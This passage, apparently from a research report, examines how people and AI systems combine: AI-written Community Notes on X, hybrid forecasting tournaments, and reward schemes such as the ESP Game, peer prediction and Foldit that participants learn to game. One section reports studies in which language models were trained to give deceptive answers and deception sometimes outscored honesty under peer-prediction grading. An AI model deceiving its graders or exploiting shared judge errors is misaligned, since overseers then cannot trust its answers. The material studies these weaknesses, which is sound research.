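On these figures, the other writers used almost four times as many ratings for each note shown. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an outside analysis, found a similar gap for September 2025 to March 2026, with 304 ratings per helpful AI note and 908 per helpful human note. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more new notes a day than just before AI writers arrived. Much of this was new coverage, since 42% of the posts with a helpful note in June had no human proposal. Another 30% had no AI proposal, so people remained important too.

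The Community Writer needs fewer ratings because it checks extensively before and after it submits a note. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of the language model Grok draft notes, and further models reject weak drafts. After submission, another program monitors the ratings and can delete a note after only three if it seems unlikely to be rated helpful. As with retiring a galaxy after a few votes, stopping this early must sometimes be a mistake, because later raters would have accepted the note.

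These filters can miss both posts that need notes and errors in the drafts. The largest stream of posts available to AI writers contained 73.4% of the posts that received a helpful human note, and the first model's selection reduced this to 55.8%. Some of the models that reject drafts are also versions of Grok, so they may make the same mistakes as the writer. The system learns from past ratings, so it gets better at writing what raters accept, which makes it more accurate only if raters catch the errors.

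X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day, based on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the number that have had a fair chance of a verdict. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can submit 500. Human writers average about 1.4% by this measure.

Raters have accepted AI notes at a higher rate than human ones, but the gap may be shrinking. R Street Institute found that raters accepted 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes in the first seven months, when AI wrote 7.4% of all notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 14.1% and 9.0% between February and early May 2026. In June, the Community Writer succeeded on 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts it wrote about from its main streams.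 These measures differ, so the decline is uncertain, but it would make sense if AI writers had already covered the easier posts.

Comparing acceptance rates directly can also mislead, because timing affects how many ratings a note gets. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, because the AI notes usually came later and had fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). Raters still scored the AI notes higher, by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but by only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes also did slightly better.

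A shortage of raters explains only part of the backlog. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. The other 46% had ten or more but still hadn't reached consensus. This weakens the R Street Institute's suggestion that sending raters to the most successful writers could nearly double the number of corrections shown. The suggestion relies on the 88.8% success rate of AI notes that reached a verdict, but notes that divide raters often never reach one.

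In February 2026, X tried a looser division of labour called collaborative notes. Grok writes a draft, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. The revisions improved the notes, especially when a suggestion challenged the main claim, but De and colleagues found that raters accepted only 1.8% of collaborative notes. The median collaborative note attracted five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. A system that keeps revising its proposals needs people to keep checking them, but each new version started without the old ratings, and only 41% of the people who had rated the first version returned for the second. Some of the low acceptance rate may reflect harder posts, since about three-quarters of them had attracted no other note.

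### When checking works

These cases suggest that checking corrects errors well when it takes less effort than producing the work, when mistakes are visible and when people can undo a change.

| Case | Is checking cheaper than producing? | Are mistakes visible? | Can people undo a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soylent | Slightly | Bad grammar often is; clashes between separate edits are not | Yes, the writer still has the original |
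| Fly brain maps | Yes, compared with tracing every neuron by hand, but it takes years | Some large errors are; missing twigs often are not | Yes, people can split or rejoin neurons |
| Wikipedia vandalism | Yes, often one look and a click | Crude damage is; plausible falsehoods are not | Yes, the site keeps old versions |
| Community Notes | Not for AI notes | Partly, since a rater may have to read the sources | Partly, since X can withdraw a note but some people will have read it |

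Wikipedia's handling of vandalism fits the rule best, and it recovered after losing a whole layer of checking for weeks. The fly brain maps show that checking can also succeed when it takes a lot of work, if somebody is willing to do it. Laboratories had a reason to do it because errors in the map would have spoiled their own research.

The cost of checking made little difference in Soylent. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average, including 48 cents for the rewrites and 38 cents for the votes on them. Cheaper votes would not have helped with the 16 errors that the proofreaders never flagged, or with two cuts that conflicted with each other.

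Writing a Community Note used to require a person to do some research, while rating one took a single click. Now AI can research and draft a note by itself, but at least ten volunteers still have to rate it. X partly makes up for this with a quota that reduces how many notes AI writers may submit after earlier ones are rejected. A network of AI agents that sends its output to human reviewers can likewise produce more than they can read, unless something similar limits its submissions.

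Undoing a mistake helps only if people do it soon enough. One study found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, but a note cannot reach everyone who has already seen the post. In the smallest stream of posts for AI note writers, where demand for notes is strongest, half the posts were more than ten hours old when they were added. Reverting a Wikipedia page restores the text, but it would not recall an email that an AI agent had sent after reading the vandalised version.

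## Forecasting with people and machines together

Forecasts, unlike Community Notes, can eventually be checked against what happened, so forecasting tournaments can compare people, machines and combinations of the two more reliably. In 2019 a system that combined people and machines beat a crowd of people, although the machines contributed less to that result than it first appears. By 2026 the best programs were about as accurate as professional forecasters, and in one tournament adding a person to the best model made its predictions worse.

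### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster who wants a low Brier score believes an event has probability q but reports p. The squared error will be (1−p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects:

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q)

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can change only (p−q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Statisticians call a score "proper" when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

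Many scores that seem reasonable are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Even a proper score encourages honesty only in people who want a good average, and a prize for first place can give them a different goal.

Some tournaments add up the squared errors over all possible answers, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. Scores then run from 0 to 2, and an even split between two answers scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

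### Weighting a crowd and adjusting its average

A crowd's forecasts become outdated as news arrives, and some people forecast much better than others, so most systems give more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Many then push the combined probability towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing.

To see why this can help, suppose three people start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that favours an event by three to one. Each forecasts 75%, so their average is also 75%. Someone who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the three ratios to get odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. Cubing the average's odds gives the same answer.

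If all three people had read the same article, 75% would already be right, and extremizing it to 96% would worsen the expected Brier score by about 0.046. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which is the same problem as counting effective votes. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite research that gives partial overlap as one reason to extremize. Another is that probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near either end tend to pull the average towards the middle.

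### SAGE and the 2019 competition

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether machines could improve on crowds. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entrant, SAGE. From April to November 2019, people answered 398 forecasting questions on subjects such as elections, disease outbreaks and oil prices. SAGE had 547 forecasters, recruited through Mechanical Turk and paid $20 a week for at least five forecasts. A control group of 538 people from the same pool used a separate platform with no machine forecasts or historical charts.

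The team randomly assigned SAGE's forecasters to three versions of the site. The first showed historical data, the second added a statistical model's forecast, and the third let people adjust the model. SAGE had charts and model forecasts for 177 of the questions. The models were simple by today's standards and mostly extended past trends in data such as exchange rates.

SAGE kept the most recent 40% of the forecasts on each question and, within that group, gave less weight to older ones. It gave more weight to people who had been accurate, who updated often in small steps, or who wrote longer explanations with more sources. It then added the machine forecast as if it came from several more people. In the best version, a model counted as eight average forecasters on questions about a time series and as four on other questions, where the models were cruder. The model therefore supplied half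 of the total weight on a time-series question that eight average people had answered, and a tenth if 72 had answered it.

The best official SAGE method scored 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale, about 10% lower than the best control method's 0.3398. The average difference was small relative to the variation between questions, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

### Where SAGE's advantage came from

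The winning method used forecasts from both SAGE and the control group, so it drew on about twice as many people as the control method. Benjamin and colleagues reran the competition on the stored forecasts to see how much each component contributed.

| What went into the combined forecast | Improvement over the best control method | Share of the full advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Control forecasters, combined by SAGE's rule | 0.010 | 31% |
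| Control and SAGE forecasters, combined by SAGE's rule | 0.032 | 97% |
| The same, plus machine forecasts | 0.033 | 100% |

Almost a third of the gain came from a better rule for combining the control group's own forecasts. The rule's main improvement was that it pushed the combined probabilities less far toward 0 or 1, especially early in the season. Adding SAGE's forecasters produced about two-thirds of the gain. This step mixed several changes, because it added more people, some of whom had seen historical charts or model forecasts. Including the machine forecasts themselves in the combination contributed only the last 3%.

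That 3% probably understates what the models could do. The models were added last, when the crowd was already large. Also, 357 of SAGE's 547 forecasters used versions of the site that showed model forecasts or let them adjust those forecasts, so the human answers already included some of the models' information. In a separate analysis of questions that the strongest model covered, combined forecasts were 6% better when the people had seen a model's forecast. Adding the model to the combination improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these individual effects was statistically significant.

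Seeing the model's forecast helped some people more than others. Benjamin and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was average for each question and lower was better. At the 25th percentile, the cutoff for the best quarter of scores, people who saw the model's forecast scored −0.537, those who saw only data scored −0.472, and the control group scored −0.486. At the median, the control group did best. The benefit was clearest when skilled forecasters answered questions with charts. They scored −0.618 with the model and −0.545 in the control group. Scores also varied most among people shown the model, so it may have misled some of them.

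The adjustable version gave no further advantage, and people rarely used its options. Training worked better. Forecasters who took a half-hour course on probability and how much to trust a model did about half a standard deviation better than those who read general articles about forecasting.

The models beat the average person but did slightly worse than the best combination of people, partly because they made a few terrible forecasts. Bad data caused most of these. For example, some agencies revise their old figures when they publish new ones, and a model trained on the earlier figures can make very inaccurate forecasts.

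People and models tended to do badly on different questions. The correlation between their scores was only 0.3, which suggests that a good rule for choosing between them on each question could have improved the forecasts. But the team found no type of question on which either consistently did better. A program trained to predict when the model would beat the crowd scored 0.60 late in the season, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining both sources on every question was safer than choosing between them.

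### Getting by with fewer people

The models were most useful when there were few human forecasters. Benjamin and colleagues simulated a shortage by removing forecasters at random, and accuracy fell less when the combined forecast included model forecasts. A tournament with many more questions would have the same shortage, because fewer people would forecast each one.

They also ran a simulation to test whether the crowd needed all of its forecasts. It used simple averages of human forecasts, without machines or skill weights.

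| Rule | Share of forecasts used | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0.397 |
| Drop forecasts at random | 62% | 0.402 |
| Regularly drop the worst forecasters | 61.4% | 0.376 |
| Also limit the number of forecasts on popular questions | 37.8% | 0.375 |

Dropping more than a third of the forecasts at random did little harm. Dropping the weakest forecasters as results came in improved the score, and then limiting the number of forecasts on popular questions saved much more effort without worsening the score. Most of the human effort in the simple average was therefore unnecessary. A project that weights forecasters by skill would probably gain less from these cuts, since it already discounts weak forecasters.

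### Bots against professionals

Language models can read the news, so they can attempt questions that SAGE's statistical models handled badly. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots, mostly language models with search tools and other software, answer the same questions as professional forecasters without seeing the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks ten leading bots by their results on other questions and combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It then scores the result against the professionals' combined forecast. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

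In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported a score of −20.03 for the bots against the professionals (95% interval −28.63 to −11.41). In spring 2026, on 99 questions, the score was −1.25 (interval −4.87 to 2.37). The second interval includes zero, so either team could have been slightly better. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

Nine of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot that spring. The ranking used total points, which penalised bots for questions they didn't answer. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered only 71 of the 99 questions, had a higher average than six of the ten professionals, although answering fewer questions makes a lucky average more likely.

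The latest results, from 1 December 2026, show a similar balance between the teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a bot team score of −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine. The professional team may be partly hybrid, because human forecasters can consult language models.

Other comparisons also put the best programs close to the best people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people finished first and second and a bot third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests programs on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people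 with exceptional forecasting records. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those people would have done on newer questions, a weakness it acknowledges. Metaculus's tests avoid this problem by giving both teams the same new questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the ForecastBench forecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer.

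### Why adding bots stopped helping

In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear difference between sizes. Scores worsened beyond ten bots and levelled off at about 50. The summer results showed the same pattern, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an old result that helps explain this. For a simple average of forecasts:

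error of the average = average error of the members − spread of their forecasts

Error here means squared error, and spread means the average squared distance from the combined forecast. Suppose one forecaster says 60%, another says 80%, and the event happens. Their errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The spread around the combined forecast of 70% is 0.01, so the combined forecast has an error of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. This error can never exceed the forecasters' average error, but in this example it is larger than the better forecaster's error of 0.04.

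Weak bots raise the members' average error, so they improve the combined forecast only if they add enough spread to outweigh that error. Many bots use the same few language models, which limits how much spread they can add. The formula is exact only for simple averages, but a median can also become less accurate if mediocre bots with similar forecasts outnumber the good ones.

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to combine five forecasts per question on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate alone, but excluding it lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so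 similar that other models could replace them. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, so these exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

Peng and colleagues used separate data to learn the weights. They tested 70 language-model forecasters in 16 groups, and in 11 groups some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest one. The groups averaged about 70 possible pairs each, so some of the successful pairs may have benefited from luck. Larger teams did not consistently do better.

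### People with language-model assistants

Experiments that give people an AI assistant provide some of the best evidence for mixing people and language models. In one experiment with 991 people, access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasts by 24% to 28%.

An AI assistant can improve people's forecasts even if they would do better to copy its answers. An experiment therefore also has to score the model alone to show whether the person adds anything. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study that did this, with 77 people and 30 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. Some people worked without AI, and others used one of four language models. Ming afterwards grouped the people who had AI by how they had used it. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 1.

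| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who went back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who questioned the model and developed its reasoning did better than the models alone and almost as well as the market. The nine who used it to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The 42 people who had a model averaged about 0.136 (lower is better), slightly better than people without AI and much worse than the models alone. The people who mostly adopted the model's answer also did much worse than the weakest model, which scored 0.071, so they must have changed some answers for the worse or used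 the model badly.

Each group had only nine people, and nobody assigned them a style of working. Those who went back and forth with the model also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and tests of reasoning, so they might have done well anyway. The study suggests that some people can improve on a good model, but it doesn't show that telling others to work the same way would help.

Crowds can also help models forecast. On questions taken from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price, which already pools many people's views. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August and found that 442 had done worse than if they had repeated the price they were given. None had clearly beaten the price after allowing for the number of tests, though this test is strict and could miss a small real improvement. The two that came closest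 were a system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median.

### A tournament where people made the best model worse

The clearest evidence against mixing people and AI comes from a study of Kickstarter, a website where people fund new products. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) took 30 technology projects that were still raising money and asked people and models to predict which would raise more. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects under supervision.

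Csaszar and colleagues measured how closely each predicted ranking matched the final one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45 and the managers as a group 0.19. Combining the best investor with Gemini gave 0.67, and no combination of people and AI beat the best model. The researchers call this an "augmentation trap", in which a final human check adds noise to a judgement that was already better.

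The design left people little to contribute. Everyone worked from the same 500-word summaries, which GPT-5 wrote and which left out the projects' names and backers' comments. Investors who would normally have phoned the founders or tried the product could not. The result is also based on only 30 projects, and the gap between Gemini and the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

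Although the managers ranked the projects poorly overall, they were good at picking the top ones. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that did best, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. The managers' mistakes were mostly about mediocre projects. This shows that a person's value can depend on which mistakes matter, but not that adding the managers would have helped, because several models did about as well on this measure.

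### How skill and shared errors explain the difference

A weaker source helps only if its errors differ enough from the better one's, and the Kickstarter figures show how demanding that condition becomes when the gap in skill is wide. Suppose a model's ranking has correlation m with the outcome, a person's has correlation h, and the two rankings have correlation c with each other. Adding them with equal weight gives a ranking whose correlation with the outcome is about:

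(m + h)/√(2 + 2c)

With m = 0.74 and h = 0.45, the reported result of 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58, which matches the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues found between the investors and the leading models. An equal mix would have beaten Gemini only if c had been below about 0.29. At c = 0.58, even the best possible weights would have raised the score only from 0.740 to about 0.7405, because the investor had almost no useful information that Gemini lacked.

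The researchers also combined Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 alone, and the combination scored 0.77. The same formula gives a correlation of about 0.77 between the two models' rankings, so they were more alike than Gemini's and the investor's. The combination still did slightly better because the two models were almost equally skilled, but the gain was too small to rule out chance.

SAGE's conditions were more favourable to mixing. Its models and its best combination of human forecasts were close in accuracy and tended to do badly on different questions. People could also search for news that the statistical models could not use. We would expect mixing to bring a modest gain under these conditions.

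Professionals and the best bots are also now close in skill, so combining them could still help. If two sources have errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.3, averaging them cuts the squared error by 35%, but at a correlation of 0.75 the cut is only 12.5%. Metaculus's contests between professionals and bots measure the gap in skill, but not how a mixed team would score.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compared human and language-model forecasts on ForecastBench and found that their errors were positively correlated. In its simulations with a correlation of 0.75, AI added little to a precise human forecast and more to a noisy one. By the same reasoning, a person adds less as the model becomes more precise. Peng and colleagues also cite a finding that more accurate language models agree more closely with human crowds. If that trend continues, people will find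 less to correct in the forecasts of better models, and their own errors will be more correlated with the models' errors.

Consulting the same models could make people's errors more alike too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that AI gives many forecasters a single authoritative source that each consults in private. A system that then adds the model's forecast counts the same information twice, as SAGE did to some extent. Asking people for a forecast both before and after they see the model's would preserve their independent view and show whether the model had improved it.

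Cost also affects whether a small gain is worth having. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At those prices, an organisation with hundreds of questions could afford human forecasts on only a few. It would do best to use them on questions where people have information the model cannot get, because SAGE's team had little success predicting when the model would fail from a question's features alone.

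## How rewards for agreement, points and accuracy get gamed

A tournament can pay forecasters for accuracy because the outcome eventually becomes known. Projects without known answers have to reward something else, and agreement among participants is the easiest thing to measure. Rewarding agreement works only as long as the right answer is also the easiest one to agree on.

### The ESP Game

The ESP Game showed the same picture to two strangers who were paired at random and could not communicate. When both typed the same word, they scored points and the word became a label for the picture. Each pair had two and a half minutes to get through 15 pictures, and every match earned the same number of points. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played, producing more than 50 million labels.

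Both players knew which words are common, although the picture was supposed to be the only thing they shared. Suppose 60% of players would type "dog" for a picture of a terrier and 10% would type "terrier". Two players would match on "dog" 36% of the time and on "terrier" 1% of the time, so even someone who recognises the breed does better by typing "dog".

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, Jain and Parkes (2013) modelled this choice. A player making little effort thinks only of the most common words that fit the picture, while one making more effort considers every word that fits. Each player then chooses the order in which to type their words. If players want to match as soon as possible, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type the most common words first, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Low effort is the best response even to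 a partner who is trying hard.

The game later adopted taboo words, as *A Framework for Exploring and Evaluating Mechanics in Human Computation Games* (2017) recounts. These were labels that players could no longer enter for a picture, usually the ones earlier pairs had given it most often. Players had to find new labels, but many were just the next most obvious word. Jain and Parkes describe a 2008 study by Weber and colleagues of Google's version of the game, in which 81% of the pictures labelled "guy" were also labelled "man". Weber's team wrote a bot that guessed the next label from the taboo words alone. On pictures with at least one taboo word, it matched its human partner 81% of the time.

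Jain and Parkes show that a different reward could work better. If players prefer to match on rare words and no longer care about speed, typing the most common words first is always a mistake, and typing the rarest first is an equilibrium. High effort is also an equilibrium when word frequencies roughly follow the pattern in English and each rarer word earns a fixed number of extra points. These results come from a model, and Google had already tried giving more points for descriptive labels, but the difference was apparently too small to change what people typed. The scheme also needs a list of the words that fit each picture, which is what the game was meant to produce. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding some of the points later, once other players have filled in the list.

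### Paying for truth without an answer key

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction, a family of payment rules that compare people's answers with one another and are designed to reward honesty. Suppose Ana reports that a hotel was bad. The system uses her report to estimate the chance that Ben, another guest, will say the same, and pays her according to how accurate that estimate is. If Ben is honest, a false report from Ana makes the estimate less accurate and lowers her payment. Calculating the payments requires knowing in advance how guests' experiences correlate.

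Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids that requirement by asking each person to answer and to predict how everyone else will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the crowd predicted. Its guarantee holds only for very large crowds, so it is impractical for a task with three or four raters.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a rule that needs only a few raters and one answer from each. They had in mind online courses where students grade one another and may not bother to read the work. Two raters answer yes or no on one shared item, and each also rates other items. Their score is:

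agreement on the shared item − agreement expected between their answers to different items

The subtraction removes any reward for giving the same answer every time. Suppose 10% of items have the property being sought, and two raters are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. On a shared item they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Each says "yes" to 90% of the true cases and 10% of the others, which comes to 18% of all items. Their answers to two different items therefore match with probability:

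0.18² + 0.82² = 0.70

Raters who work honestly earn the difference, about 0.12, while those who always answer "no" earn nothing. If both raters instead copy one AI model that is also right 90% of the time, they always agree on the shared item, and their answers to different items match as often as before.

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
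|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Work honestly | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Copy the same model | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Say "yes" to odd-numbered items | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The copiers are no more accurate than the honest raters but earn two and a half times as much, because they also agree with each other when the model is wrong. The rule can't distinguish raters who agree because they are right from raters who agree because they used the same source. The last row shows that the source doesn't need to contain any information about the items.

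Copying is tempting even for a rater acting alone. If the partner is honest, a copier earns 0.12, the same as an honest rater, without doing the work. If the partner copies, the rater earns 0.30 by copying too, but only 0.12 by rating honestly.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort is the equilibrium with the highest reward under their rule, but their model assumes that raters who make no effort guess at random and so have no shortcut in common. Students grading essays share shortcuts such as length and spelling, and anyone with access to a popular language model has a better one.

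### Checking a few answers instead

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a 2014 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers played a simple peer-prediction game that showed them the possible payments. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers on fixed pay, who had no financial reason to be honest, told the truth more often. The evidence is mixed, though, because other experiments found that people did report honestly under such rules. The 2014 game was simple and ran for many rounds, which made the better-paid lie easy to find.

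Some payment rules use only the raters' reports, and their designers don't know how those reports should be distributed. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved that under any such rule, there are situations where everyone earns more by reporting a shared signal that takes little effort to observe.

Their alternative is to have a trusted person check a random share of the items, which works much like using gold-standard items. The project pays raters by results on the checked items and a flat amount for the rest. In the example above, a careful rater scores 0.144 against correct answers after the same kind of subtraction, while "always no" and the odd-number trick score zero. If a full point is worth $5, careful work earns an extra 72 cents on a checked item. A rater who values the effort at 6 cents an item will find careful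 work worthwhile once the project checks more than one item in 12.

Gao and colleagues found that, for the methods they examined, adding peer prediction on the unchecked items never reduces the number of spot checks a project needs and may increase it. With spot checks alone, a rater deciding whether to work honestly can ignore what the other raters do. Under peer prediction, if all the other raters use a shortcut, a rater loses money by abandoning it, so the checks must make up for that loss as well.

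This comparison counts only the number of checks and treats the rewards as free, which suits grades and points better than wages. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that earlier comparisons of spot-checking and peer prediction contradicted one another partly because they used different measures of success. It proposes rating each peer-prediction method by the amount of spot-checking that would work equally well.

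Spot checks also only partly solve the copying problem. Someone who copies a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.144, the same as a careful person. Copiers no longer get a bonus for matching each other, but copying is still less work. Copying may be fine if the project only wants accurate labels. If the project wants people to catch the model's mistakes, its spot checks need to include items the model gets wrong, where copiers score badly.

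Another approach keeps peer prediction but accounts for the model's answers. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the project run the suspected model itself. The scoring then rewards people only for what they add to the model, because it compares a shared item only with other items to which the model gave the same answer. Two exact copiers agree just as often across those items as on the shared one, so their score falls from 0.30 to 0. Honest raters score 0.32 on items the model marked "yes" and about 0.015 on the rest, for an average of 0.07.

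Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing some workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters, including some who copied GPT-4. On a task that asked which of two AI answers was better, the new method scored a randomly chosen worker above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of the older methods and 68% for Dawid and Skene's. The gap was smaller on labelling toxic comments, at 91% to 89%. The older methods often did better when the cheaters answered at random instead of copying.

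The method depends on guessing which model people are using. When the project ran a different model from the one cheaters used, the cheaters' answers often still correlated with those of honest workers, so copying still had some value. The method also offers little protection against someone who does the work and then blends their own answer with the model's.

### Peer prediction among language models

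Researchers have begun to use these rules to train and test language models on questions that are hard to grade. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had a small model, the "expert", estimate the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. If reading answer A raises the estimated probability of answer B from 1% to 4%, A's score is the logarithm of four. An informative, honest answer should help the expert predict the other answer more than a misleading one would.

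Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers. Retraining it with peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. They explain that an expert too weak to solve the problem has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer makes its estimate less accurate and gets a lower score.

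The weakness is the same as with human raters. In a test with four models and a larger expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the models were deceptive. Scoring was more resistant to deception with a much smaller expert, and a model that switched to deception alone generally scored lower as a result. Across topics in mathematics, scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80, but in general knowledge the correlation was −0.56. Most of the deception came from instructions to deceive, and all of the models are now old.

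*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes a system in which several models judge a generator's answers and earn rewards for agreeing with one another, while the generator learns to satisfy the majority. Panels of nine or more models have proved to be worth about two independent votes, so a generator trained this way could learn the errors its judges share.

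### Points for folding proteins

Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington, scores players by a physical calculation, so they gain nothing by agreeing with each other. A protein is a chain of amino acids that naturally folds into the shape with the lowest energy. Players bend a chain on screen, and a program called Rosetta estimates the energy of the resulting shape. Shapes with lower energy score higher.

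When the researchers asked players to design proteins from scratch, shapes that would probably not fold properly got high scores. *Protein design by citizen scientists*, Koepnick's 2019 doctoral dissertation, describes how the team responded to each of these shapes.

| What high-scoring players built | Why it was a poor protein | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| One long spiral (a helix) with no interior | Nothing holds it in a single folded shape | At least 30% of the chain has to be buried inside |
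| A core full of alanine and glycine, the smallest amino acids | Its parts can slide past one another | Neither may appear in helices or sheets |
| Large amino acids that barely touch their neighbours | They may bind somewhere else instead | A penalty for large ones with too little contact |

The players were only doing what the score rewarded. Trained protein designers had never exposed these gaps in the score because they already knew not to build such proteins. The fixes were cruder than the designers' knowledge. Natural helices often contain alanine, so the alanine ban excludes some good designs, but the software could check it fast enough to update the score as players moved the chain.

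With these rules in place, 6 of the first 12 designs the team made in the laboratory folded as intended. But all of the top designs were bundles of helices, because those scored best. *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, by Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019), reports that players produced a wide range of mixed shapes after a new rule limited helices to half of the chain. These designs looked just like experts' work, but only 4 of the 37 the team tested folded properly.

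The cause was an error in Rosetta, which underestimated the energy of strained bends in the chain. Professionals had rarely encountered it because they usually started from pieces of natural proteins, which seldom contain such bends. Koepnick and Haydon, in a blog post with the same title as the dissertation, say that players led them toward the problem by noticing a discrepancy in the design tools. The team corrected the energy calculation, restricted players to unstrained loops and added new tools. After these changes, 46 of 97 mixed designs folded properly. Because the team made the changes together and players had also gained experience, the figures don't show how much the corrected calculation contributed.

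Foldit is the most encouraging case here because its designers fixed the scoring errors that players exploited, and Rosetta's other users got the corrected calculation too. They could do this because they had laboratory tests, whose results the score could not influence. Experts had inspected the 37 designs without finding the strained bends, and without the laboratory the designs would have looked like a success. The score also missed some good designs. Five of the 56 that succeeded overall were not top scorers, and the team tested them because players had flagged them as favourites.

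### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

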